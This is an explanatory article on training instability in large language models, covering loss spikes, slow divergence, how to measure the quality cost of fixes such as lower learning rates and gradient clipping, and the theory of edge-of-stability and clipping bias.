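# What training-stability fixes cost in model quality, and which cost least

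## How large-model training becomes unstable and how the cost of a fix is measured

A neural network's training run is unstable when it fails to keep reducing the network's error. In large language models, the error usually either jumps suddenly or creeps upward late in the run and stays up. Engineers' remedies include lowering the learning rate, tightening limits on gradients, bounding internal values and adding noise. Some of these also hold back learning, so a run can finish smoothly and still produce a worse model than a less restrained run would have. Researchers have to measure the difference by experiment, and the result depends heavily on how they set up the comparison.

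### One training step

A language model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions, so lower is better. Validation loss is the same quantity measured on text the model was not trained on.

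At each step, the training program draws a random sample of the data, called a mini-batch, and computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss on that batch with respect to each parameter. An optimiser then moves the parameters in a direction that should lower the loss. Because the batch is a sample, the gradient is a noisy estimate of the slope on the whole data set.

The learning rate scales every parameter update. It follows a schedule in which a warm-up raises it from near zero to a peak and a decay then lowers it. For the 7-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, warm-up took 2,000 steps to reach a peak of 3×10⁻⁴, and the team planned the decay over 5 trillion tokens.

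The usual optimiser is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from the earlier optimiser Adam. Writing gₜ for the gradient at step t, it keeps two running averages for each parameter:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Both start at zero, so early values come out too small. AdamW corrects this with m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ), and then updates the parameters θ:

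θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − sₜ[η·m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε) + λθₜ₋₁]

Here η is the peak learning rate, sₜ is the schedule (a number between 0 and 1), ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. The division by √v̂ₜ distinguishes the Adam family. Because of it, parameters with large and small gradients all move by roughly η or less, and multiplying every gradient by the same constant would leave the step almost unchanged. With β₂ = 0.95, a common setting, the estimate of gradient size mainly reflects about the last twenty steps.

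In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that the default implementations in popular libraries depart from this formula by also multiplying the weight decay by η. Lowering the learning rate in those implementations therefore weakens the weight decay too.

Before the gradient enters the two averages, most recipes clip it:

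g ← g·min(1, c/‖g‖)

The norm ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and c is the threshold. With c = 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of norm 5 to a fifth of its size without changing its direction, and leaves a gradient of norm 0.5 unchanged. Clipping is "global" when it uses one norm for the whole model, computed as if all the gradients formed a single vector. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_*, a standard implementation, computes the norm this way. The method goes back to *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012), which describes the loss as a valley with a steep wall. An ordinary step taken at the wall moves the parameters far away, but a clipped step lands back in the smooth region beside it.

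### Fast spikes and slow divergence

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss, which may or may not recover. How long a spike lasts seems to matter more than how high it goes. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an account of training the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, narrow spikes lasted a few steps and did little harm, while wide ones could push benchmark results close to random guessing. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that the loss jumped and never came back down on its own. If nobody notices such a jump, the job keeps running and the model fails to converge.

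Slow divergence is a gradual, lasting rise in loss, often near the end of training. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the compute-optimal amount for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical loss curves for most of training, but then the loss of the higher-rate run began to climb and never recovered. Chen and colleagues call these events "time-bomb spikes", though they look like slow divergence. Short tests can miss them. When Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 4 to 16 billion tokens, the shorter runs ended before the serious damage appeared.

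A model can have both forms of instability at once. The predecessor of OLMo 2 had sudden spikes in loss and gradient norm on top of slow growth in the gradient norm, and its developers judged that the combination would make larger runs diverge. They also found that spikes in the gradient norm often preceded spikes in the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a later family of open models, includes a statistical analysis that found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. A rise of one standard deviation in the log gradient norm over those steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.8 to 1.9. This warning comes too late for a person to act on, so the response has to come from automatic rules such as clipping.

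### Where failures start

Four places inside a run account for much of the trouble.

- **Attention logits.** An attention layer scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a "query" vector with a "key" vector, and turns those scores into weights. If the scores grow very large, nearly all the weight collapses onto single tokens; QK-norm, which normalises queries and keys first, bounds them.
- **Output logits.** These are the scores for each vocabulary item from which the model computes next-token probabilities. They can drift far from zero, typically late in training, and the z-loss is a small penalty against that drift.
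- **Optimiser state.** The averages m and v carry the past forward, so one freak gradient distorts many later updates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGC*, regard this contamination as the common route by which very different triggers end in a spike.
- **Number formats.** Large runs do most of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant decimal digits. In the 28-million-parameter models of Chen and colleagues, lower precision in the output layer brought failure earlier, and 32-bit arithmetic there kept all five runs stable.

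Something outside the network may trigger the instability. The OLMo 2 team traced many spikes to documents containing long repeated sequences, though the same sequence could be harmless when the data was in a different order. Wang and colleagues identify silent hardware faults as another possible trigger. A sharply curved loss surface also limits how large a learning rate any run can tolerate.

### Quality cost and the fair test

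The quality cost of a fix is how much it raises final validation loss, or lowers benchmark accuracy, compared with training without it, when both runs use the same training compute and are properly tuned. This cost can be zero or negative.

Both "final" and "equal compute" matter in that definition. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that two optimisers can swap places while the learning rate decays, so a comparison made mid-run may reverse by the end. In the OLMo 2 experiments, a peak learning rate of 6×10⁻⁴ beat 3×10⁻⁴ at first, and the lower rate caught up only well past 200 billion tokens. Unequal run lengths can also create a false effect. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (2026), a study of distillation (training one model on another's outputs), reports that the main ratio in a first analysis, 5.2, came purely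 from mixing in runs eight times shorter than the rest. Compute must also include the fix's own overhead. A 32-bit output layer can appear to do no harm when runs are compared at equal tokens but still do worse at equal training time, because it runs much more slowly on current chips.

Two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random starting parameters and data order, finish with different losses. For a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the standard deviation across seeds at about 0.008. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so an apparent increase in loss of 0.01 means very little if it comes from one run with the fix and one without. Using five seeds for each would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.005. These numbers come from a small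 data set and will not carry over exactly to other settings. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), 111-million-parameter models varied very little between seeds except at the highest learning rates, where stabilisers are studied and where some runs spiked and did not fully recover.

Replication is possible at moderate scale. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for almost every setting up to 3.1 billion parameters, which was enough to rule out gains above roughly 0.005 from the method it tested. It notes that such replication is uncommon at this scale.

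Each arm of the comparison must run at its own best learning rate, and experimenters break this condition more often than any other. If a stabiliser shortens the typical update, its best peak learning rate will be higher than the plain recipe's, because the larger rate makes up for the shorter steps. The figures below are invented.

| Peak learning rate | Final loss, plain | Final loss, with stabiliser | Apparent cost |
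|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.00 | 3.06 | +0.06 |
| 0.002 | **2.96** | 3.01 | +0.05 |
| 0.004 | 2.98 | **2.98** | 0.00 |
| 0.008 | 3.10 | 3.00 | −0.10 |

If both arms use the plain recipe's best learning rate, 0.002, the stabiliser appears to have a quality cost of 0.05. At 0.004 it appears to have none, and at 0.008 it looks like a large improvement. The fair comparison uses each arm's best result, 2.98 with the stabiliser and 2.96 without, which gives a quality cost of 0.02.

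Comparing methods at a single shared learning rate can mislead in real experiments too. Chen and colleagues replaced AdamW in the output layer with SGD with momentum, an older optimiser that follows the running mean of the gradients without dividing by their size. In their 162-million-parameter models, the change raised the loss from 3.642 to 3.683 at a peak learning rate of 0.1, but lowered it from 3.733 to 3.649 at 0.175. When each version used its best rate in the sweep, both reached 3.642. This tie is provisional because AdamW did best at the lowest rate they tried and might have done better at a lower one.

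The possible error is considerable. By tuning only AdamW's learning rate, Wen and colleagues made a widely copied training recipe for a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. That matches many of the gains claimed for new optimisers. The learning rate is the first setting to tune, but the survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) also lists warm-up length, decay schedule, β₁ and β₂, weight decay, clipping, batch size and precision settings, and recommends comparable tuning budgets for both arms of a comparison. Experimenters should also choose the learning rate on different data from those used for the final score, because otherwise the arm with more tuning attempts gains an advantage by chance.

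### Two measures of stability

Quality cost needs a companion measure of how stable a recipe is. Wortsman and colleagues introduced learning-rate sensitivity. Let ℓ(η) be the final validation loss at peak learning rate η, ℓₘᵢₙ the lowest such loss in a range [a, b], and ℓ₀ the loss before training. Then

sensitivity = average over η in [a, b] of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓₘᵢₙ]

The cap at ℓ₀ keeps one diverged run from dominating the average. Wortsman and colleagues' standard sweep covers seven learning rates from 3×10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻¹. A low sensitivity means that a badly chosen rate does little damage, which is valuable when a developer can afford only one large run. But sensitivity doesn't measure how good the best model is. In the invented table, the plain recipe has a sensitivity of 0.05 and the stabilised one about 0.03, although the plain recipe produces the better model. Wortsman and colleagues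 warn that a network that performs at random at every learning rate would have a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. The measure also loses its meaning when a fix changes what the learning rate does, and the range of rates has to move if the best rate moves.

The common measure of sudden jumps is the spike score, the share of loss values that fall far from a rolling average. Wang and colleagues count values at least ten standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. They drew on the OLMo 2 team's score, which uses a threshold of seven, as do Chen and colleagues. *MXNorm* (2026), a paper on a more efficient normalisation method, adds up how far the loss rises beyond three standard deviations, and *K2-Horizon* uses a rolling median. Spike scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

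A low spike score is also weak evidence that a model is good. A loss that climbs slowly raises the rolling average too, so the detector may never flag it. For this reason, *EnergyCal* (2026), a study of spikes in sparse models, reports final validation loss alongside its spike measure. In the 162-million-parameter models, Chen and colleagues found the same average spike score, 0.038%, with output-layer momentum settings of 0.9 and 0.99, but the final losses were 3.855 and 3.644 respectively.

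### What the remedies restrain

The remedies differ most usefully in what they act on.

| What the remedy acts on | Examples |
|---|---|
| Every update | Lower peak learning rate, longer warm-up |
| Unusually large gradients | Global clipping, clipping each weight matrix against its own recent norm |
| A named internal quantity | QK-norm for attention logits, z-loss for output logits |
| The optimiser or the arithmetic | Changes to β₂ or ε, a 32-bit output layer |
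| The running of the job | Skipping batches, restarting from an earlier checkpoint |
| Nothing in particular (added noise) | Random disturbances to gradients or parameters |

Lowering the learning rate is a general fix that restrains all learning, whatever the cause of the instability. QK-norm is targeted because it acts on a quantity known to grow before training fails. Clipping can be general or targeted, depending on its threshold. Google's *FAQ* on tuning neural networks suggests a threshold near the 90th percentile of observed gradient norms, which clips about one step in ten. It describes clipping more than half of all updates as "a strange way of reducing the learning rate", though the two are less alike under AdamW, where dividing by gradient size cancels much of any constant shrinkage. Adding noise disturbs updates without bounding them, so any benefit must come from a different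 mechanism.

### The cost of no fix

Without a fix, wide loss spikes and unrecovered jumps damage the model directly. A slow divergence also wastes compute, because most of the budget has been used by the time the loss starts to rise, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint repeats part of the training.

Instability can also reduce model quality less visibly, by forcing the developer to use too low a learning rate. Any network becomes unstable at a high enough rate, and Google's guide treats this as a problem only when it has that effect. The guide recommends finding the best rate in a sweep, then checking the loss curves at rates just above it. If the loss rises for stretches of training at those rates, instability is probably what stops higher rates from working, and fixing it usually improves the model. The guide recommends lowering the rate only as a last resort. An untreated run may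 therefore finish without a single spike because its learning rate is lower than would otherwise be best. In that case, a stabiliser that makes the higher rate usable can improve model quality.

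## Why theory expects a small learning rate to leave a model undertrained

The theoretical case against a small learning rate starts with a bowl-shaped loss surface, steep in some directions and shallow in others, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Real loss surfaces are more complicated, but this one is enough to show why a high rate can destabilize training and a low one slows it.

### Steep and shallow directions

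Take one direction, and let x be the distance from the bottom of the bowl. The loss is ½λx², where λ is the curvature. (In the AdamW formula λ stood for weight decay; from here on it means curvature.) The gradient is λx, so one step of plain gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ

After t steps the remaining error is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times the original. This error shrinks only if η is below 2/λ. Above that value, every step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it on the other side.

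*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient descent on a quadratic evolves separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). There are as many of these directions as parameters, and they all share a single learning rate, η. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if η < 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest curvature.

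Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in another. The stability limit on the learning rate is 2/100 = 0.02. At a rate of 0.021, the error in the steep direction grows by 10% per step and is about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. At 0.01, the steep error vanishes in a single step, because 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0. The shallow error shrinks by a factor of 0.999 per step, and about 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps. At 0.001, less than 1% of the steep error remains after 50 steps, but about 90% of the shallow error remains after 1,000. Getting the shallow error down to 37% would take 10,000 steps. The tenfold cut therefore slows progress in the shallow direction to add a safety margin in the steep one, which had already converged.

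Practical optimisers change these numbers but do not remove the conflict. With ordinary momentum set to 0.9, Cohen and colleagues' formula raises the largest tolerable curvature from 2/η to 3.8/η. Adam also rescales each direction, which can narrow the spread of curvatures. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of rescaling as division by a power of the Hessian. A power of one half would reduce the ratio between the two curvatures in the example from 1,000 to about 32, so the shallow direction would still lag, but by much less.

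### Gradient noise and the case for decay

So far a smaller rate has only drawbacks. It gains an advantage once the gradients are noisy, as mini-batch gradients are. Let each gradient carry an independent random error εₜ with variance s²:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ − ηεₜ

The error no longer goes to zero. Its variance V settles where the shrinkage balances the fresh noise, at V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²s². Solving for V and multiplying by λ/2 gives the loss that remains:

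noise floor = ηs² / (2(2 − ηλ))

Zhang and colleagues derive the same expression, with s² equal to the noise variance of a single example divided by the batch size. At a constant learning rate, further training cannot bring the expected loss in that direction below this floor. When ηλ is small, the floor is close to ηs²/4, so cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers it about tenfold. Deliberately adding noise to the gradient raises s² and therefore the floor.

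The two effects can be put together in the same example. Start with an error of 1 in each direction, set s² to 4, and train for 1,000 steps. The expected final loss, in thousandths, is:

| Learning rate | Not yet learned | Left by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 6.76 | 28.65 | 35.41 |
| 0.001 throughout | 40.94 | 1.23 | 42.17 |
| 0.01 for 900 steps, then 0.001 for 100 | 8.09 | 9.26 | 17.35 |

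The low rate does worst because it makes too little progress in the shallow direction. The high rate does nearly as badly because it leaves too much noise in the steep direction. Switching from the high rate to the low one late in the run halves the loss. Most of the gain comes from the steep direction, where noise accounts for 0.02 of the loss at the high rate and about 0.001 after the switch. The rate can stay high until near the end, as the shallow direction requires, because steep directions respond to a lower rate within a few dozen steps.

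The example also shows why a cut in the learning rate can look better than it is. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied programs that tune the learning rate automatically to reduce the loss over a limited number of steps. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, these programs set rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude, because a lower rate damps fluctuations in steep directions at once, while the lost progress in shallow ones appears much later. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, which neural networks have. An engineer who lowers the rate after a loss spike can therefore expect the loss to fall almost immediately, whether or not the cut improves the finished model.

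Like learning-rate decay, averaging the parameters over recent steps lowers the floor in Zhang and colleagues' model. With a suitable averaging window, it does so without slowing learning.

### The river valley and the summed learning rate

This matters more when more of a language model's loss lies along shallow directions. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) conjecture that long-run progress happens mainly in those directions. They picture the loss surface as a river valley, with steep hillsides and a river that descends gently along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the hillsides while travelling quickly downstream. The bouncing keeps the measured loss high, which hides the progress. When the rate decays, the parameters settle towards the river and the loss drops sharply.

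Under their assumptions, the distance a run has moved along the river is roughly the sum of its learning rates so far, and the extra loss from bouncing is proportional to the current rate. A run that keeps a low rate throughout stays near the river but does not get far along it.

Their proof covers stochastic gradient descent rather than Adam, and it assumes a straight river with no noise along it and learning rates small enough that training never becomes unstable. They also found modest supporting evidence in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model they trained, by measuring the loss on the straight line between pairs of checkpoints. The loss dipped and rose again between two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, as it would across a valley, but fell smoothly between the start and end of a decay phase.

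In a toy language of cities and residents' names, the loss surface is flat in the directions that correspond to cities where nearly everyone shares one name, and steep in those for cities where names vary widely. If real text behaves the same way, which is still a hypothesis, a low learning rate would mainly delay the learning of near-certain facts.

A formula fitted to full training runs gives the summed learning rate a similar role. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, propose that the validation loss at step s follows

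L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates up to that step. S₂ measures the benefit of decay: it adds up every reduction in the rate so far, and phases in each one's effect over roughly the next thousand steps. The other symbols are constants fitted to data. For a 594-million-parameter model with a peak rate of 2×10⁻⁴, they found

L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

They fitted this to two runs of 20,000 steps, and it predicted the loss under other schedules of 60,000 steps with an average error of about 0.2%.

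The fitted equation predicts a higher loss when the learning rate is cut early. Holding the peak rate for all 20,000 steps gives S₁ = 4 and a predicted loss of 2.828. Halving the rate after 500 steps and keeping it there gives 2.876, because S₁ falls to about 2 and the small gain from S₂ does not make up for it. Holding the peak for 16,000 steps and then decaying linearly to zero gives 2.778. This late decay reduces S₁ by only a tenth, which raises the predicted loss by 0.012, while the increase in S₂ lowers it by 0.062. These losses are predicted, not measured, but their order matches the two-direction example.

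Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found a similar law by a different method. Two runs with the same summed learning rate ended at similar losses, but the gap was too large to ignore, so they added a more detailed decay term to account for it. They then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss and got a long constant phase followed by a decay. This schedule beat the usual cosine schedule in a 400-million-parameter model.

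Theory for simpler regression problems gives the same trade-off. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), the sum of the learning rates so far determines both how much the model has learned and how much noise from earlier steps has been removed. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that lowering the rate reduces new noise but also slows the removal of earlier noise.

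Neither law identifies the best peak learning rate. Tissue and colleagues state theirs for a fixed peak, and Luo and colleagues assume the peak is already well chosen. Neither formula has a term for instability, so taken literally, each would predict faster progress at a dangerously high rate. The laws are more useful for estimating the effect of cutting the rate during a run than the effect of using a lower peak from the start.

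### Curvature that follows the learning rate

The bowl's fixed curvature determines the highest usable learning rate. In a real network, curvature changes during training, and the learning rate influences its final value.

Cohen and colleagues trained small networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole data set at every step and so has no sampling noise. The largest curvature of the loss, which they call the sharpness, rose until it reached 2/η, the stability limit for a learning rate of η, and then hovered there, in a regime called the edge of stability. In one network trained at η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss the run would have diverged, but here the loss recovered and kept falling unevenly.

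A lower rate therefore gives less protection against instability than it would in the bowl. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at a rate of 2/200 until the sharpness reached its limit of 200, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness started rising immediately and stopped only at the new limit of 300, which used up the margin the cut had created. Some rates are small enough that the sharpness never reaches its limit, but training at them is slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a larger one. Cohen and colleagues call such rates "completely unreasonable" for standard image networks.

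The run does not diverge because third-order terms in the loss, which a quadratic lacks, create a feedback loop that pushes the sharpness back down when it nears 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) credits earlier theory with proving that this loop exists.

Sharpening is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. Cohen and colleagues saw less of it in wider networks and on easier tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that it happens only when a model's sharpness would settle above its starting level and the learning rate is low enough to let it rise. Lowering the learning rate could therefore give some models lasting protection from instability and protect others only briefly.

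### The edge in language models

Language models train on noisy mini-batches with AdamW, so 2/η is no longer the right threshold. Cai, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) tested for the edge by simulation instead in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* At a saved checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and froze Adam's estimates of gradient size. They also added a penalty to cancel any downward curvature, because such curvature would make a quadratic diverge at every learning rate. They then simulated 25 to 50 training steps at several multiples of the real learning rate, using the same batches each time. If the lowest multiple that made the parameters diverge was between 0.9 and 1.1, they counted the checkpoint as being at the edge.

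They applied the test to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. Many checkpoints were at the edge, but not all. In the three larger model sizes, 54 of 90 checkpoints were at the edge at the three lowest peak learning rates, the highest of which was four times the lowest. If curvature had not adapted to the learning rate, runs with such different rates would be very unlikely to be so close to their own limits so often.

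The experiments with sudden cuts are the nearest thing to a test of temporary safety in a language model. In the 43-million-parameter model, the outcome depended on the starting rate and on the size of the cut:

| Peak rate | Rate after the cut, as a share of the peak | Later checkpoints at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 70% | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 70% | 7 |
| 0.0005 | 70% | none |
| 0.002 | 60% | none |
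| 0.002 | 30% | none |

A modest cut from a high rate thus kept the run away from the edge only temporarily, while a deep cut kept it away for as long as measurements continued. Even then, curvature seems to have risen and removed part of the margin. If curvature stays constant, a run at the edge whose rate is cut to 60% should tolerate about 1.67 times its new rate, but the median after that cut was 1.3.

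The edge also disappeared at small batch sizes. With 256 sequences per batch, none of the tested multiples made training explode from step 3,600 on, whereas with 512 or 1,024 the run stayed near the edge for most of training.

At a very high peak learning rate of 0.04, the estimated limit was on average only about a tenth of the rate in use, and final evaluation loss was higher than at moderate peaks. But being somewhat past the estimated limit was not harmful in itself. The best peak for the 787-million-parameter model was 0.0025, and at least four of the ten checkpoints tested in that run were already past the limit. Lowering the rate until it is comfortably below the estimated limit could therefore mean giving up the best setting. All these models used QK-norm and a further attention stabiliser, so the results describe networks that already had some protection.

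Meterez, Nair and colleagues tested how well the bowl describes a language model's loss in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (July 2026). They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint, they trained for another tenth of the run on a local quadratic approximation of the loss, then measured the real loss at the resulting parameters. The approximation was good late in training. At a batch size of 1,024, the quadratic from the 90% checkpoint predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for the whole of the next tenth. The quadratic from the 10% checkpoint was that accurate for only 0.3% of the run.

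This result supports the quadratic's account of the final decay much better than its account of the early and middle phases, when the high peak rate is supposed to help. It also held mainly for a cosine schedule; with a constant rate and parameter averaging, the quadratic tracked the real run very poorly.

Meterez and colleagues also ran a stability test and disputed the small-batch finding in an earlier version of the Cai study. A simulation of at most 50 steps processes very few tokens when batches are small, so it may end before an instability appears. Their own simulations lasted up to a tenth of the token budget and varied both batch size and learning rate. They found that runs were within a factor of two of the edge at every batch size, down to a single sequence. The limit depended on the learning rate alone at large batches, but on the ratio of learning rate to batch size at small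 ones, which suggests that gradient noise is the cause there.

The objection about simulation length is persuasive, but the disagreement is partly about definitions, since a factor of two is a much looser standard than Cai and colleagues' 10%. The two groups agree that large-batch training usually runs close to the edge, and that runs leave it as the learning rate decays. Meterez and colleagues saw curvature start to grow again at that point.

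They also measured how the remaining loss was distributed across directions at the end of training. The share per direction fell very slowly from steeper to flatter directions, so within the range they could resolve, the millions of flat directions together held far more of the loss than the few steep ones. This supports the undertraining argument, but the measurement does not distinguish loss due to incomplete learning from loss due to noise. In their well-tuned runs, the loss fell with training length as theory predicts when noise dominates. Slow learning in flat directions is therefore more likely to be the main source of remaining loss at learning rates well below the tuned one than at rates near it.

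### What a quadratic leaves out

The theory treats the loss as a convex quadratic, which has only one minimum. Every stable learning rate reaches that minimum given enough steps and a final decay, so in this theory a low rate only delays training and doesn't change the final model. A real network can reach many different solutions, and the learning rate may affect which one it reaches. Meterez and colleagues acknowledge that gradient noise steers training towards flatter regions, and that a quadratic cannot show this because its curvature never changes. They infer that the effect is weak by the end of training because their approximation matches well there. The approximation fails early in training, so it cannot rule out a large effect at that stage.

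The theory also does not connect curvature to what a model can do. Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether sharp solutions differ in any important way from flatter ones. Two language models with the same validation loss could still differ in benchmark accuracy or in how well they respond to later training, and the equations above cannot predict such differences. Nor do they give how much a small learning rate reduces quality. Calculating that would require the curvatures and noise levels of a whole run, so researchers have to measure it by training the same model at different learning rates.

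Both studies of language models removed rare, extreme sequences before testing stability. Cai and colleagues dropped sequences that contained rarely seen tokens. Meterez and colleagues dropped the most extreme 1% of sequences, and without that filter nearly every setting they tried diverged after a single large spike. They attribute this to the way Adam divides each step by an estimate of gradient size. A token that has not appeared for many steps receives no gradient, so the estimate for its parameters decays almost to zero. When the token returns, dividing by that estimate can produce an enormous step, especially in their test, which kept the estimates frozen. Halving the learning rate only halves such a step, and it halves every ordinary step too.

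## When theory expects gradient clipping to bias training

Unlike a lower learning rate, clipping shrinks only large gradients, so it can change where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) shows that, for gradient descent without Adam's rescaling, clipping only delays training when gradients are exact but can leave a permanent error when they are computed from mini-batches.

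### Exact gradients

When the gradient is computed on the whole data set, clipping slows early training by shortening steps without changing their direction. Gradients shrink as the parameters approach a minimum, so their norm eventually falls below the threshold c and clipping stops.

With a loss of x²/2, a starting point of x = 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, unclipped gradient descent shrinks x by 10% per step and brings it below 1 after 44 steps. Clipping at c = 1 limits each step to 0.1, so x takes 990 steps to reach 1. After that, the two runs behave identically.

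For general losses, Koloskova and colleagues bound the average gradient norm over T steps by a constant times

√(F₀/ηT) + F₀/(ηTc)

where F₀ is the height of the starting loss above its lowest value. Only the last term comes from clipping, and it shrinks faster than the other as training continues. If c is at least as large as the gradient norm the run is aiming for, clipping at most doubles the bound.

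### Mini-batch gradients

A mini-batch gradient can be large even where the true gradient is zero, so clipping may never stop. For example, suppose the loss is still x²/2, with its minimum at 0, and each mini-batch gradient is x + ξ, where the noise ξ is +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The noise averages zero, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1, so unclipped training with a decaying learning rate settles at 0.

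Now clip at 1. At x = 0 the two possible gradients are 9 and −1. Clipping cuts the 9 to 1 and leaves the −1 alone, so the average becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and x drifts upwards. For x between 0 and 2, the average clipped gradient is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (x − 1)

which is zero at x = 8/9. Training settles at about 0.89, where the loss is 0.40 above its minimum. Learning-rate decay removes the noise around this point but does not move the point itself. Koloskova and colleagues saw the same thing on a quadratic loss with skewed noise: a smaller learning rate brought unclipped runs closer to the minimum but did not help clipped ones.

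Nine batches in ten have their minimum at x = 1, and the tenth has its minimum at x = −9. Clipping discards the size of the rare, large gradient, which is the only indication of how far away the tenth batch's minimum is. For any threshold c up to 9, training settles at x = 1 − c/9. As c decreases, this point moves from the mean of the batch minima, 0, towards their median, 1. Bell-shaped noise centred on zero would cause no shift, because clipping would cut equally on both sides.

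The general result needs a measure of noise. Let σ² be an upper bound on the average squared distance between a mini-batch gradient and the true gradient. In the example σ² = 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, so σ = 3. Koloskova and colleagues prove that clipped training with a small enough learning rate reaches a point where the true gradient norm is of order

min{σ, σ²/c}

"Of order" means up to a constant factor. Once c is above σ, raising it further reduces the error in proportion.

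They also prove a matching lower bound. For any threshold c up to 2σ, there is a loss and a noise distribution for which every point where training settles has a true gradient norm of at least σ/12. For larger thresholds, the lower bound is σ²/(6c). So neither a better proof nor a smaller learning rate can improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor, unless we know more about the noise than its variance.

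This is a worst case, and the problem that produces it depends on the threshold. In the example, c = 9 removes the error completely. For a threshold of 10 with the same σ, the proof uses a different problem, in which about 2.3% of batches have a gradient larger by 20, and training settles where the true gradient is about 0.22. The theorem gives the error that is possible when only σ is known, and a particular network's error may be far smaller. Larger batches also help, because averaging over twice as many independent examples halves σ² and therefore σ²/c.

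### Curvature that grows with the gradient

The main theoretical argument for clipping is that it permits larger steps. A fixed learning rate has to suit the most sharply curved region that a run crosses. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, measured curvature while training a recurrent language model and found that it was high where gradients were large. They turned this into a condition called (L₀, L₁)-smoothness:

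‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖

The left side is the size of the largest curvature at x. L₀ limits the curvature where the gradient is zero, and L₁ sets how fast the limit rises with the gradient's size. Setting L₁ to zero gives the usual assumption that one limit holds everywhere.

Suppose both constants are 1 and the gradient norm starts at 1,000. Curvature there could be as high as 1,001, so the stability limit on the learning rate, 2 divided by curvature, could be as low as about 0.002. Near the minimum the limit is close to 2, but an unclipped run at a fixed rate has to stay below 0.002 throughout to be safe. With c = 1 and a learning rate of 1, clipping divides the first gradient by 1,000, so the run starts at an effective rate of 0.001, which rises as gradients shrink.

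Zhang, He and colleagues proved that this advantage can be arbitrarily large. Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues later found and corrected errors in the half of the proof about fixed learning rates (*Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, 2022). With both constants at 1 and gradients of up to a million, clipped descent needs at most about 20F₀/ε² steps to reach a small gradient norm ε. For any fixed learning rate, there is a loss on which unclipped descent needs at least about 34,000F₀/ε² steps. Because this comparison is with a constant learning rate, a warm-up might capture part of the same benefit, since it also keeps the rate low at the start.

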